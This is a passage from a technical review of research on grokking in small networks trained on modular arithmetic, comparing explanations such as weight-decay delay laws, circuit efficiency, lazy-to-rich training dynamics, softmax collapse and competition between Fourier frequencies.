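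Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs, most of them with one-layer transformers learning modular addition. The delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). In 15 runs on a different task, sparse parity, the norm was larger at the end of training than at memorisation, and there was no delay, as the law predicts. A version of the law that forecasts the delay from measurements at memorisation was off by 35% on average.

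Truong and colleagues' account of the rate is less convincing. In ten runs with ηλ = 0.001, the squared norm shrank by about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it faster, by 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002 per step. The slower rate is what one would expect if gradients were opposing the decay of some weights. Truong and colleagues instead conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction, because they compare 0.0014 with 0.001, which is the decay rate for the norm rather than the squared norm.

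The proof also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly once it fits the training set. The paper's sufficient condition requires a width well above 2,000, and the experiments used 128. Truong and colleagues point out that an exponential curve nevertheless fits the measured norms very closely. The decay rate can't explain the difference between experiments. Those ten runs took 1,000 steps on average to go from memorisation to generalisation, whereas the main network of Nanda and colleagues, with the same learning rate and weight decay, took more than 8,000. That network was trained on 30% of the table instead of 50%, with a different modulus. In the law, these differences can affect the delay only through the norms or the unspecified constant.

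Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, starts from a simpler model that can be solved exactly. The model's output is linear in its weights, the loss is squared error, and training uses heavy-ball momentum, in which each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one. With few training examples, many changes to the weights leave every training prediction as it was. Some of these also leave all other predictions unchanged and so never matter. The rest alter the answers on unseen inputs, and Kim calls them the grokking subspace. The training loss exerts no force there, so only weight decay acts. The time for this component to shrink from an initial size d to a small size ε is approximately

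((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · log(d/ε)

if the decay comes from a penalty added to the loss. If decay acts on the weights directly, the factor 1 − β disappears:

(1/(ηλ)) · log(d/ε)

Momentum accumulates the gradient of a penalty over many steps but doesn't accumulate direct decay, so at β = 0.95 the penalty acts twenty times faster than direct decay.

In this model, cleanup removes what is left of the random starting weights in directions the training data never constrained, rather than a lookup table. Kim checked the formula on a model with 60 weights, eight training examples and a twelve-dimensional grokking subspace. Midway through training, Kim multiplied the weights' component in that subspace by a constant c. This left the training predictions unchanged and shifted the delay in proportion to log c, exactly as calculated.

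Kim's test on a real grokking task was much smaller, using one MLP, one random seed and addition modulo 17. The network fitted its 158 training sums by about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Across 27 combinations of η, λ and β, the time to 90% among the runs that reached it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The late fall in test loss was 25% slower than predicted. The component that Kim had marked as the grokking subspace at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly than that, which suggests that the relevant directions had moved as the network learned new features.

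Kim says the theory does not explain, among other things, feature learning, adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, or the abruptness of the jump in test accuracy, so it leaves out much of what happens in a grokking transformer. Both papers still support 1/(ηλ) as the natural unit of time, but the number of units a network needs is much less predictable.

### Compression after generalisation

Both theories concern the wait for good test performance, and removal may continue after that. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a single-author preprint by the first author of the delay law, measures for how long. The measure is the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions that the embedding uses appreciably. Every matrix has a set of singular values σ_i, which give its strength along independent directions. With p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j², the effective rank is

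exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10. If one direction has nearly all the strength, the value is close to 1.

Truong trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall parameter norm fixed at a value that differed between settings. In the settings where the network learned addition fastest, the embedding's effective rank fell from about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% to about 7 at the end of training. Across the settings where the embedding compressed, its effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value. Since the overall norm was fixed, this drop was a reorganisation of the embedding, not a general shrinking of the network.

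Networks with similar effective ranks when they generalise can also end training with very different ones. Two networks trained at neighbouring norm settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking. The first, which never quite reached perfect test accuracy, ended at 42, and the second ended at 12.

After reaching 90% test accuracy, the networks took a median of 18,000 more steps to come close to their final rank on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as they had taken to generalise. The median depends on what counts as close, but it was always at least 10,000 steps. Rank also fell after grokking when the networks were trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm, from a median of 37 to 18 on addition and from 23 to 3 on a parity task.

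In one-layer transformers, the rank at grokking overstated the final rank by less, at 1.3 to 1.5 times its value, while the median lag was about 27,000 steps. Only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy, and Truong left out the other five.

The architecture affects how much of the compression happens before the network generalises. In a separate experiment, Truong compared an MLP, a plain transformer and the same transformer with LayerNorm, a common component of language models that standardises the activations for each example.

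| Network | Share of compression complete at grokking | Rank at grokking relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 times |
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 times |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 times |

The two transformers differed only in LayerNorm, so the comparison isolates its effect, but it used few random seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps. Truong treats the direction of the effect as the finding and the sizes as provisional. The cause is unknown. One possible explanation was that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings, which could let it answer correctly before they compress. Truong tested this by adding a simpler normalisation that removes only the scale, a test specified in advance. The share of compression complete at grokking was 0.90, which contradicts this explanation.

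Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues (2024), who, by Truong's account, found that low-rank solutions appear across all the weight matrices as test loss drops at grokking. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Truong measures the lag to the point where the rank has almost stopped falling. If the rank starts to drop before or during the jump in accuracy and keeps falling for thousands of steps, the drop will appear to coincide with grokking even though the rank levels off much later. The plain transformer, with 87% of its compression done at grokking, fits both findings. Truong's measurements also centre on the embedding, while Yunis and colleagues looked at every matrix. The lag seems well supported within Truong's experiments, but they all use small networks, and no independent group has replicated the timing.

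The end of training is also an unreliable reference point. After grokking, some of the MLPs with weak weight decay settled at a rank of about 22, then dropped to about 4 much later, while their overall norm roughly doubled. An experimenter who stopped training before the drop would have taken 22 for the final rank.

### What cleanup leaves behind

Even long training leaves some components in place that the network appears not to need. The main network of Nanda and colleagues kept a sixth embedding frequency that its later layers barely used. Training continued for 26,000 epochs after cleanup ended, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink that frequency by a factor of more than a hundred billion, so something was maintaining it. Random fluctuations in the updates are unlikely to preserve only one frequency among 56, so it probably still contributed slightly to the network's answers on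 the training data.

Weight decay had also left some slightly harmful activity in the logits. This may be a trace of the lookup table or just an imperfection in the waves, since the ablations don't distinguish the two. It was far too weak to change an answer.

A network with a low effective rank can still depend on its weaker directions. Truong cites work by Xu on networks that learn several tasks at once. The final solution seemed to lie along a few main directions, but it stopped working when Xu removed the weaker ones.

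One result seems at first to contradict the whole idea of cleanup. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, found that redundancy between neurons increases late in training. They trained a two-layer network with 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity and computed a quantity called O-information for subsets of those groups:

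Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ[H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)]

H is entropy, the uncertainty in a set of variables, measured in bits, and n is the number of variables. Three copies of one random bit give Ω = +1, because each repeats what the others contain. Two independent bits and a third that records whether they differ give Ω = −1, because any two determine the third even though no two are related on their own. Clauw and colleagues call the first relation redundancy and the second synergy. As test accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy increased, and they interpret this phase as compression.

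The contradiction is only apparent, because "redundant" has two meanings here. The memorising circuit becomes redundant in that the network gives the same training answers without it. Clauw and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean overlap in information, which can grow as unneeded parts disappear. If neurons that each stored different training sums all come to follow a few shared waves, they will have more information in common. Clauw and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and their measure depends on how they group the neurons, but the pruning experiments would lead one to expect a change in this direction.

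Duplicated neurons are redundant in another way. The 44 neurons that Nanda and colleagues found at frequency 14 have overlapping functions, so the network could probably lose one of them with little damage, though not all 44. Weight decay puts little pressure on the network to remove the duplicates. Suppose a ReLU neuron with input weights a and an output weight b is replaced with two copies whose weights are a/√2 and b/√2. Each copy contributes half of the original output, and the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises, stays the same.

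The five key frequencies are not duplicates in this sense, since the network did worse without any one of them.

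## Why does the memorising circuit shrink, and does this require weight decay?

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so the memorising circuit fades only if the gradient restores it less than it restores the generalising circuit. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difference to circuit efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

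### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues treat training as the minimisation of

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy on the training set and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm. (This is the older, penalty form of weight decay. Their experiments used AdamW, which behaves somewhat differently.)

A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower L_CE by scaling up its logits. If the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the other 112, L_CE is about 0.005, and if it is 20 higher, L_CE is about 0.0000002. Larger logits require larger weights, which raise the second term, so each circuit grows only until the two effects balance. A more efficient circuit lowers L_CE more for each unit of norm, so it settles at a greater strength. If the generalising circuit is the more efficient one, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit reduces the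 total loss without changing the training answers.

On this account, grokking requires three things. The network must be able to form both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient. The generalising circuit must also develop more slowly, because otherwise the network would generalise straight away.

Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are sufficient by simulating two fixed lookup tables, a generalising one that was right on every example and a memorising one that was right only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table contributed. When the generalising table had half the norm of the memorising one and a starting value that made it grow slowly, it began to grow appreciably around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising table. When it had twice the norm instead, it never grew. When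 both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation does not show why generalising circuits develop slowly in real networks, and they leave that question open.

They also tracked both circuits in a real training run of a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the parameter norm had reached its peak. By about step 1,500, the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct logits than the memorising circuit, but test loss started to fall only around step 3,500. After step 4,000, test loss kept falling even though the generalising circuit's contribution was shrinking. Varma and colleagues infer that this late improvement came from the removal of wrong answers that the memorising circuit still favoured on unseen sums. Their measure tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution,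 so the crossover step is approximate.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so the norm it needs for a given logit should rise as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, so it needs no extra norm. With few examples, memorising should need less norm than generalising. At some larger dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. They expect a network to grok when its training set is well above this size, but not when it is well below.

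For addition modulo 113, they put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 sums, or about 12% of the table. Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the same table, which is above this threshold, but saw no generalisation within 40,000 epochs. The theory implies that those networks needed longer training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) provides some support for this. They trained five one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for modulus 97, and all generalised after 32,000 to 80,000 steps.

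Since the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, it should be the same at any strength of weight decay. Stronger decay should only make the change happen sooner. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on ungrokking, in which a generalising network returns to memorisation when trained further on too little data. This casts doubt on Nanda and colleagues' guess that only heavy decay makes the rule preferable for a modulus as small as 53. If Varma and colleagues are right, the networks that failed at λ = 1 may have needed only more time.

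However, the task alone does not determine the critical size. Varma and colleagues themselves call it an oversimplified concept, because the random starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### Measuring efficiency

To test the theory, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained memorising networks on completely random answers, which leave no rule to learn. To get generalising networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves expected from the addition algorithm. They varied the weight decay, the training set size and the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and recorded the norm and the correct logit at the end of each run.

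As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm on average to produce logits of a given size when the training set was larger, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm regardless of training set size.

The memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than the generalising ones, and the most efficient of them were more efficient than some generalising networks. Among the generalising networks, variation between seeds hid the relation between norm and logits until Varma and colleagues compared runs with the same seed and training set but different weight decay. They suspect that networks with different key frequencies implement the same algorithm with different efficiency. Generalising circuits are therefore more efficient on average, but the generalising circuit in a particular network may not be more efficient than the memorising one.

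Random answers may also exaggerate how much a network must store to memorise real sums. With real sums, it can store one answer for both 50 + 80 and 80 + 50. With random answers, the two usually differ, so it has to store both. Varma and colleagues mention these two kinds of memorisation but don't think the difference matters for their analysis. The difference would not change the direction of the result, though it could shift the critical size.

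### When a less efficient circuit survives

The generalising circuit may not completely replace the memorising circuit, even if it is more efficient. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem (D.4) about when the best arrangement contains one circuit or several.

In a network with κ layers of weights, ReLU neurons and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. To scale a circuit's output by a factor w, you therefore have to scale its weights by w^(1/κ). Let P_i be the norm of circuit i at a standard strength of 1. At strength w_i, its squared norm is w_i^(2/κ)P_i². The theorem assumes that at standard strength all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples. The training loss then depends only on the sum of the strengths, and the best way to divide that sum is the one with the smallest total squared norm:

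Σ w_i^(2/κ) P_i²

If κ is 2 or more, the minimum has only the most efficient circuit, and the others have zero strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to

P_i^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

In their simulation, Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2, with a norm of 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. The exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the memorising circuit is 2⁻³, or one eighth, as strong as the generalising circuit. The table compares ways of dividing a total strength of 9.

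| Generalising strength | Memorising strength | Total squared norm, κ = 1.2 | Total squared norm, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 38.3 | 15 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 36 |

At κ = 1.2, a circuit's squared norm grows faster than its strength, so a small amount of any circuit adds little squared norm, and a mixture of circuits has the lowest total. At κ = 2, squared norm is proportional to strength, and the total is lowest when all the strength goes to the more efficient generalising circuit and none to the memorising one. If two circuits are equally efficient at κ = 2, every division of strength between them gives the same total, as with duplicated neurons.

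A one-layer transformer passes its input through several weight matrices in turn, so κ should be above 2, and the theorem would predict that the memorising circuit disappears. But near the critical size, some of Varma and colleagues' networks reached only middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. This suggests that both circuits survived. The theorem is probably too strict for such networks because it assumes that the two circuits use separate weights and produce identical logits. Real circuits can share neurons, and their logits are unlikely to match exactly.

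The theorem also identifies the best arrangement but does not show that training reaches it. Suppose κ is 4 and the network has only the memorising circuit, at strength 9. Moving 0.01 of that strength to the generalising circuit adds 0.1 to the squared norm, while shrinking the memorising circuit removes less than 0.01. This first step towards the better circuit increases the total, so in this model a network that had only memorised could get stuck.

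### Norm minimisation without circuits

You can also describe the effect of weight decay without dividing the network into circuits. Musat (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Grokking* that once a network fits its training set, its parameters move in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest while keeping the fit perfect.

Musat illustrates this with a model that has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model reached roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. With those weights, its output for 3 + 5 would be 10, because the first number is multiplied by zero and the second is doubled. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved the model along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), the point on the line closest to zero, where it adds correctly. With weaker decay,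 the model stayed closer to the line but took longer to get near (1, 1).

The gradient does not oppose this movement because it is perpendicular to the line. Musat proves that the same holds near the set of perfect fits for a much wider class of networks. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network with enough weights to memorise the data, and infinitesimally small learning rates and weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) independently derives the same two stages: fast fitting, then a slow reduction of the norm.

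Musat also trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction that would reduce the weight norm fastest. The two agreed most closely during the jump in test performance. To study the embeddings separately, Musat assumed that the later layer always has the best weights for the current embeddings. Under this assumption, the embeddings move towards the arrangement that lets the network fit the data with the smallest weight norm. Simulations based on this approximation reproduced the delay and the circular embeddings.

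These results explain why the norm falls after memorisation, but a smaller norm doesn't always improve generalisation. Suppose the rule had been "double the second number", which also fits the example 1, 1 → 2. The model would have had the right weights at (0, 2), and weight decay would have moved it away from them to (1, 1). Minimising the norm leads to generalisation only when the rule is among the lowest-norm ways to fit the data. The circuit efficiency explanation depends on the same condition.

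Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the whole sequence occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their model has more weights than training examples and starts from random values. They show that training error falls quickly, while test error stays high long afterwards but eventually becomes as small as desired given enough data. Weakening the weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. Xu and colleagues point out that Boursier and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the early solution generalises badly or that the later one generalises well.

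Weight decay is essential in the ridge model because, as in Kim's linear model, nothing else removes the random starting values that the training data leave unconstrained. The ridge model never builds a separate memorising circuit that it later discards.

### Grokking with a rising norm

Other networks, such as Power and colleagues' division network, grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their explanation incomplete. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a falling parameter norm can't be the general cause. They trained a two-layer MLP on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose.

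They attribute the delay to features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input. Early in training, a network can be "lazy", meaning that its weights change so little that its features stay almost as they were at the random start. Its output is then approximately a linear function of the change in its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A lazy network fits the training set by recombining its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the network does poorly on unseen examples until it enters what Kumar and colleagues call the rich regime, in which the features change.

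Multiplying a network's output by a large constant α makes the network lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the training set and the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues found that increasing α lengthened the delay and that reducing it could eliminate grokking, including in the kind of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. Large starting weights also make a network lazier, which may be why earlier studies linked grokking to a large initial norm. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear networks first, therefore describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

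Kumar and colleagues analysed the transition mathematically on a simpler task, in which the answer is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, but one that learns new features can manage with far fewer. With a number of examples between these amounts, the lazy solution generalises poorly, while the later solution, which uses learned features, can generalise well. The network again grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while its norm rose.

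These experiments refute the claim that grokking requires the norm to fall. They are weaker evidence against the circuit-efficiency explanation, because a network can come to use its norm more efficiently while the norm is growing. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a built-in bias with an effect similar to weight decay. Soudry and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear classifiers, and *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) builds on it. When a straight boundary can separate the classes and the loss resembles cross-entropy, the norm grows without limit, but the weights turn towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction gives the largest gap in output for a given norm, which is close to what circuit efficiency measures. The result does not cover Kumar and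 colleagues' networks, which were trained with squared error. Under that loss, outputs have fixed targets, so scaling them up doesn't help.

Thilak and colleagues (2022) proposed another cause, bursts of instability they called slingshots, which occur with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), sudden changes in test performance accompanied these bursts and rapid increases in the parameter norm. Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking, because Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent, which isn't adaptive, and most of Varma and colleagues' runs had no slingshots. They may still affect the timing of grokking in some networks.

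### When arithmetic errors stop learning

Rounding errors may explain why many networks seem to need weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that these errors can stop training before the network generalises.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In the common 32-bit number format, precision is limited, and adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the correct logit is about 16 higher than a wrong one, the wrong answer's exponential is too small to change the sum. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

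Varma and colleagues describe how a network that has fit its training set can keep lowering its cross-entropy by making all its logits larger. Prieto and colleagues found that most of the gradient then goes towards scaling up the logits, which doesn't change the network's answers. Weight decay limits this growth, but without it the logits rise until the arithmetic fails.

In MLPs trained to add modulo 113 without weight decay, test accuracy began to rise at some training set sizes, then stopped rising when softmax collapse set in. Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while 16-bit arithmetic brought it on sooner. Setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way, which supports the idea that softmax collapse causes the stall.

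Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to x + 1 when the logit x is zero or positive and 1/(1 − x) when it is negative. With this change, MLPs grokked without any regularisation on modular addition and other common grokking tasks, including an addition setting in which the ordinary softmax had left test accuracy at chance. Their parameter norm rose substantially as they grokked. In a separate experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalised without the usual delay.

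Small training sets are easy to fit, so the logits become extreme sooner and the collapse can come before test accuracy starts to improve. This would explain why weight decay seems necessary on small training sets but not on larger ones. It may also be why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay (λ = 0), although their runs may just have been too short.

Softmax collapse explains why learning stops, but not why a network that keeps learning eventually learns the rule. So Prieto and colleagues' experiments don't rule out an efficiency bias in gradient descent.

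### Linear models that need no decay

Even a linear classifier can generalise late without weight decay. In the model that Vedantam and colleagues study, the correct boundary passes through the origin, but the classifier has an adjustable constant term, the bias, that can shift the boundary. The training points closest to the boundary can pull the bias away from zero if one class has more of them. The shift equals the bias divided by the norm of the weights, and the norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the bias stays constant, the shift at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

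This route to generalisation is very slow, but it does not involve removing a memorising circuit. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* notes that in such a setting the delay does not usually appear on standard test data, but does appear when many test examples lie close to the boundary.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that does have a memorising part. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one weak but reliable feature equal to εy, and d features of pure noise. The model's output is

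uvεy + w · z

where z is the noise and u, v and w are adjustable. The product θ = εuv measures how much of the answer comes from the reliable feature. The noise features can help the model fit the training examples by chance correlation, but on new examples they only interfere.

In one experiment, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 training examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01. The noise weights adjusted quickly, while θ grew slowly because its signal was so weak. On the slow part of the path, without weight decay, the noise weights are approximately

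w = (1 − θ)ŵ

where ŵ is the best fit to the labels from noise alone. As θ approaches 1, the noise weights shrink towards zero. The training loss itself causes this. Squared error gives each output a fixed target, so as the reliable feature accounts for more of the target, less remains for the noise to fit. For 95% test accuracy, θ has to reach about 0.83, and by then the noise weights are down to about 17% of ŵ.

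Weight decay worked against generalisation here. With ε = 0.01, θ = 1 requires uv = 100. If u and v are both 10, their squares add up to 200, while in theory the squared norm of ŵ is only about 9. Weight decay therefore favours fitting the noise, because the correct rule needs a much larger squared norm. At λ = 0.001, the model never reached 95% test accuracy.

The training loss can drive the change only because there are fewer noise features than training examples. The noise features therefore can't fit every label exactly, and only the reliable feature can remove the remaining error. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they can fit every label, which leaves no error to strengthen the rule, and in Gning and Dohmatob's analysis the model ends at chance accuracy. That case is closer to the one Varma and colleagues consider, in which the memorising circuit already gets every training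 answer right and something besides the remaining training error has to favour the rule.

### Where the explanations conflict

The clearest conflict is over whether the weight norm has to fall for grokking to occur. The evidence is against a theory based on weight decay alone, because Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed grokking while the norm rose, in different networks and with different losses. Circuit efficiency can still explain what happens when weight decay is present, which is all that Varma and colleagues claim it explains.

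Weight decay may matter more for removing memorised content than for generalisation. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the memorising part shrinks without weight decay because the outputs have fixed targets. Cross-entropy has no fixed targets, so a growing generalising circuit could outweigh the memorising circuit without shrinking it. Rising test accuracy without weight decay is therefore not evidence of cleanup. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes an experiment by a different Xu and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on two classes of points after flipping some of the labels. The network memorised the flipped labels very early and later reached nearly the best possible test accuracy, but it still reproduced the flipped labels. Doshi and colleagues' unregularised networks did the same on modular addition, and weight decay eliminated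 the wrong answers.

Weight decay still strongly influences whether networks grok within a given number of steps. Manir and Rupa call it the dominant control in their experiments on addition modulo 97, where both too little and too much prevented generalisation. But some of their comparisons don't isolate its effect. Their four-layer MLPs with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, failed in all five runs at λ = 0.002 and succeeded in all five at λ = 0.0005, but the successful networks were also twice as wide and had three times the learning rate. Manir and Rupa believe the stronger decay kept the failed networks from memorising at all, which would be a different failure from memorising without generalising.

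Three of the explanations address different questions, so all three could apply to the same transformer. Laziness determines how late the useful features develop, softmax collapse determines whether learning continues long enough for them to develop, and efficiency determines which circuit the network favours once it has both. The linear models show that test performance can also lag behind training performance for other reasons, so a late rise in test accuracy does not by itself show that a network has replaced one circuit with another.

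## When several solutions work, which one survives?

Circuit efficiency explains why a generalising circuit can displace a memorising one, but modular addition has many generalising circuits. For modulus 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three of them. A trained network typically relies on one small set of frequencies, and the same network trained from different starting weights often ends up with a different set.

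### Which frequencies survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked in the starting weights for signs of which frequencies would remain after training. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 80% of the addition table for modulus 59. The network's input was the two numbers' 128-dimensional embeddings, concatenated. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5, the decay timescale was only 200 steps. Because the training set covered so much of the table, the network may have generalised with little delay. The experiment therefore mainly concerns which generalising solutions survive.

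For each frequency k, they computed the Fourier component of the embedding,

F_k = Σ e^(−2πikn/59) E_n

where E_n is the embedding of the number n, and took its squared size as the frequency's signal. A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strength. During training most of the signals fell almost to zero, and three to five frequencies survived.

Ding and colleagues then took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training set. A frequency's survival rate is the share of those runs in which it remained at the end. On average, survival rate and initial signal had a correlation of 0.85. In a single run, a strong initial signal did not guarantee survival.

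One experiment tested whether the initial signal causes survival by enlarging or shrinking a single frequency in the starting embedding and leaving the rest alone. A frequency much stronger than the others survived nearly every time, and one much weaker rarely did. This is the best evidence in the study because the intervention changed only that frequency's initial strength.

Weight decay shrank all the signals in the first few steps, but those that shrank more slowly were more likely to survive. A linear classifier using each frequency's initial signal and early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will disappear is right 83 to 90% of the time. Unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups, the classifier adds little to the evidence from the intervention.

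On the full table, all frequencies are equally efficient individually, so efficiency can't explain why one survives and another doesn't. Doubling every number modulo 59 keeps all the sums correct and turns a circuit with frequency k into one with frequency 2k, with weights of the same size. Since 59 is prime, multiplying by other numbers can turn any frequency into any other. Sets of frequencies can still differ in efficiency, because some combinations separate the answers better than others.

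### Why more than one remains

When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency and removed the rest, the network could not do the task. With two frequencies, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

The addition formula shows why a network that uses only one frequency has to scale its wave up so much. With one frequency and modulus 59, the correct answer scores 1 and its closest rival scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. To make the correct logit 10 higher than every other, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 1,800. With the frequencies 3, 15 and 17 together, the correct answer scores 3 and its closest rival about 1.94, so the network only has to multiply each wave by about 9.4. Varma and colleagues' theorem about competing circuits does not apply here, because different frequencies produce different logits.

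Two frequencies can be enough. Ding and colleagues kept only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, removing the rest from the starting embedding, and the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ using just those two. When they kept two random frequencies instead, others grew back and at least three survived. The first pair may have started with stronger signals, or its frequencies may have complemented each other better. When they kept only one frequency, the network ended with four.

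Networks kept more frequencies when the embedding or the modulus was larger, and fewer when weight decay was stronger. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. Ding and colleagues interpret the extra frequencies in large embeddings as redundancy that might make a network more robust. On that reading, spare capacity reduces the pressure on a network to remove solutions it doesn't need.

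They also fitted equations in which each signal's rate of change depends linearly on all the signals. The equations reproduced the first 1,000 steps well and suggested that some frequencies help each other while others compete. But the equations have so many adjustable coefficients that a good fit is weak evidence that one frequency suppresses another.

### Competition inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the head start at the level of individual neurons in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with one.

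For a given frequency, a neuron's input weights follow a wave with phase φ and its output weights follow a wave with phase ψ. (The phase says where the wave starts.) If the neuron squares its input, it multiplies the waves for a and b, and the product contains

cos(w_k(a + b) + 2φ)

The output weights reinforce the correct answer most when ψ = 2φ. He and colleagues show that the mismatch 2φ − ψ controls how quickly the phases line up and how quickly the wave grows. A wave that starts large and nearly aligned grows faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. They prove this for neurons that square their input and start with small weights, and their experiments with ReLU neurons end in the same pattern.

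The grokking run used 75% of the table for training and a weight decay of 2. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, but at different rates. Weight decay then removed the weaker ones while the leading frequency continued to grow, and test loss fell. Cleanup therefore removed frequencies that were already weaker during memorisation, when the network still answered unseen sums wrongly.

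Across He and colleagues' whole network, all 11 frequencies survived, unlike in Ding and colleagues' networks. One likely reason is that each neuron in He and colleagues' network had its own weights for every number, so it could settle on a frequency independently of the others. In Ding and colleagues' networks, all the neurons received the numbers through one shared embedding under heavy weight decay.

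He and colleagues also question whether the extra frequencies are redundant. They found that, for a fixed number of neurons, spreading the neurons over all the frequencies gave the largest gap between the correct logit and the others. A network can therefore have more frequencies than it needs for correct answers and still use its weights efficiently.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

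The training method affects how many neurons carry the solution. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with Adam and the older, penalty form of weight decay. They measured the size a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights in the first hidden layer and computed an effective number of neurons:

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

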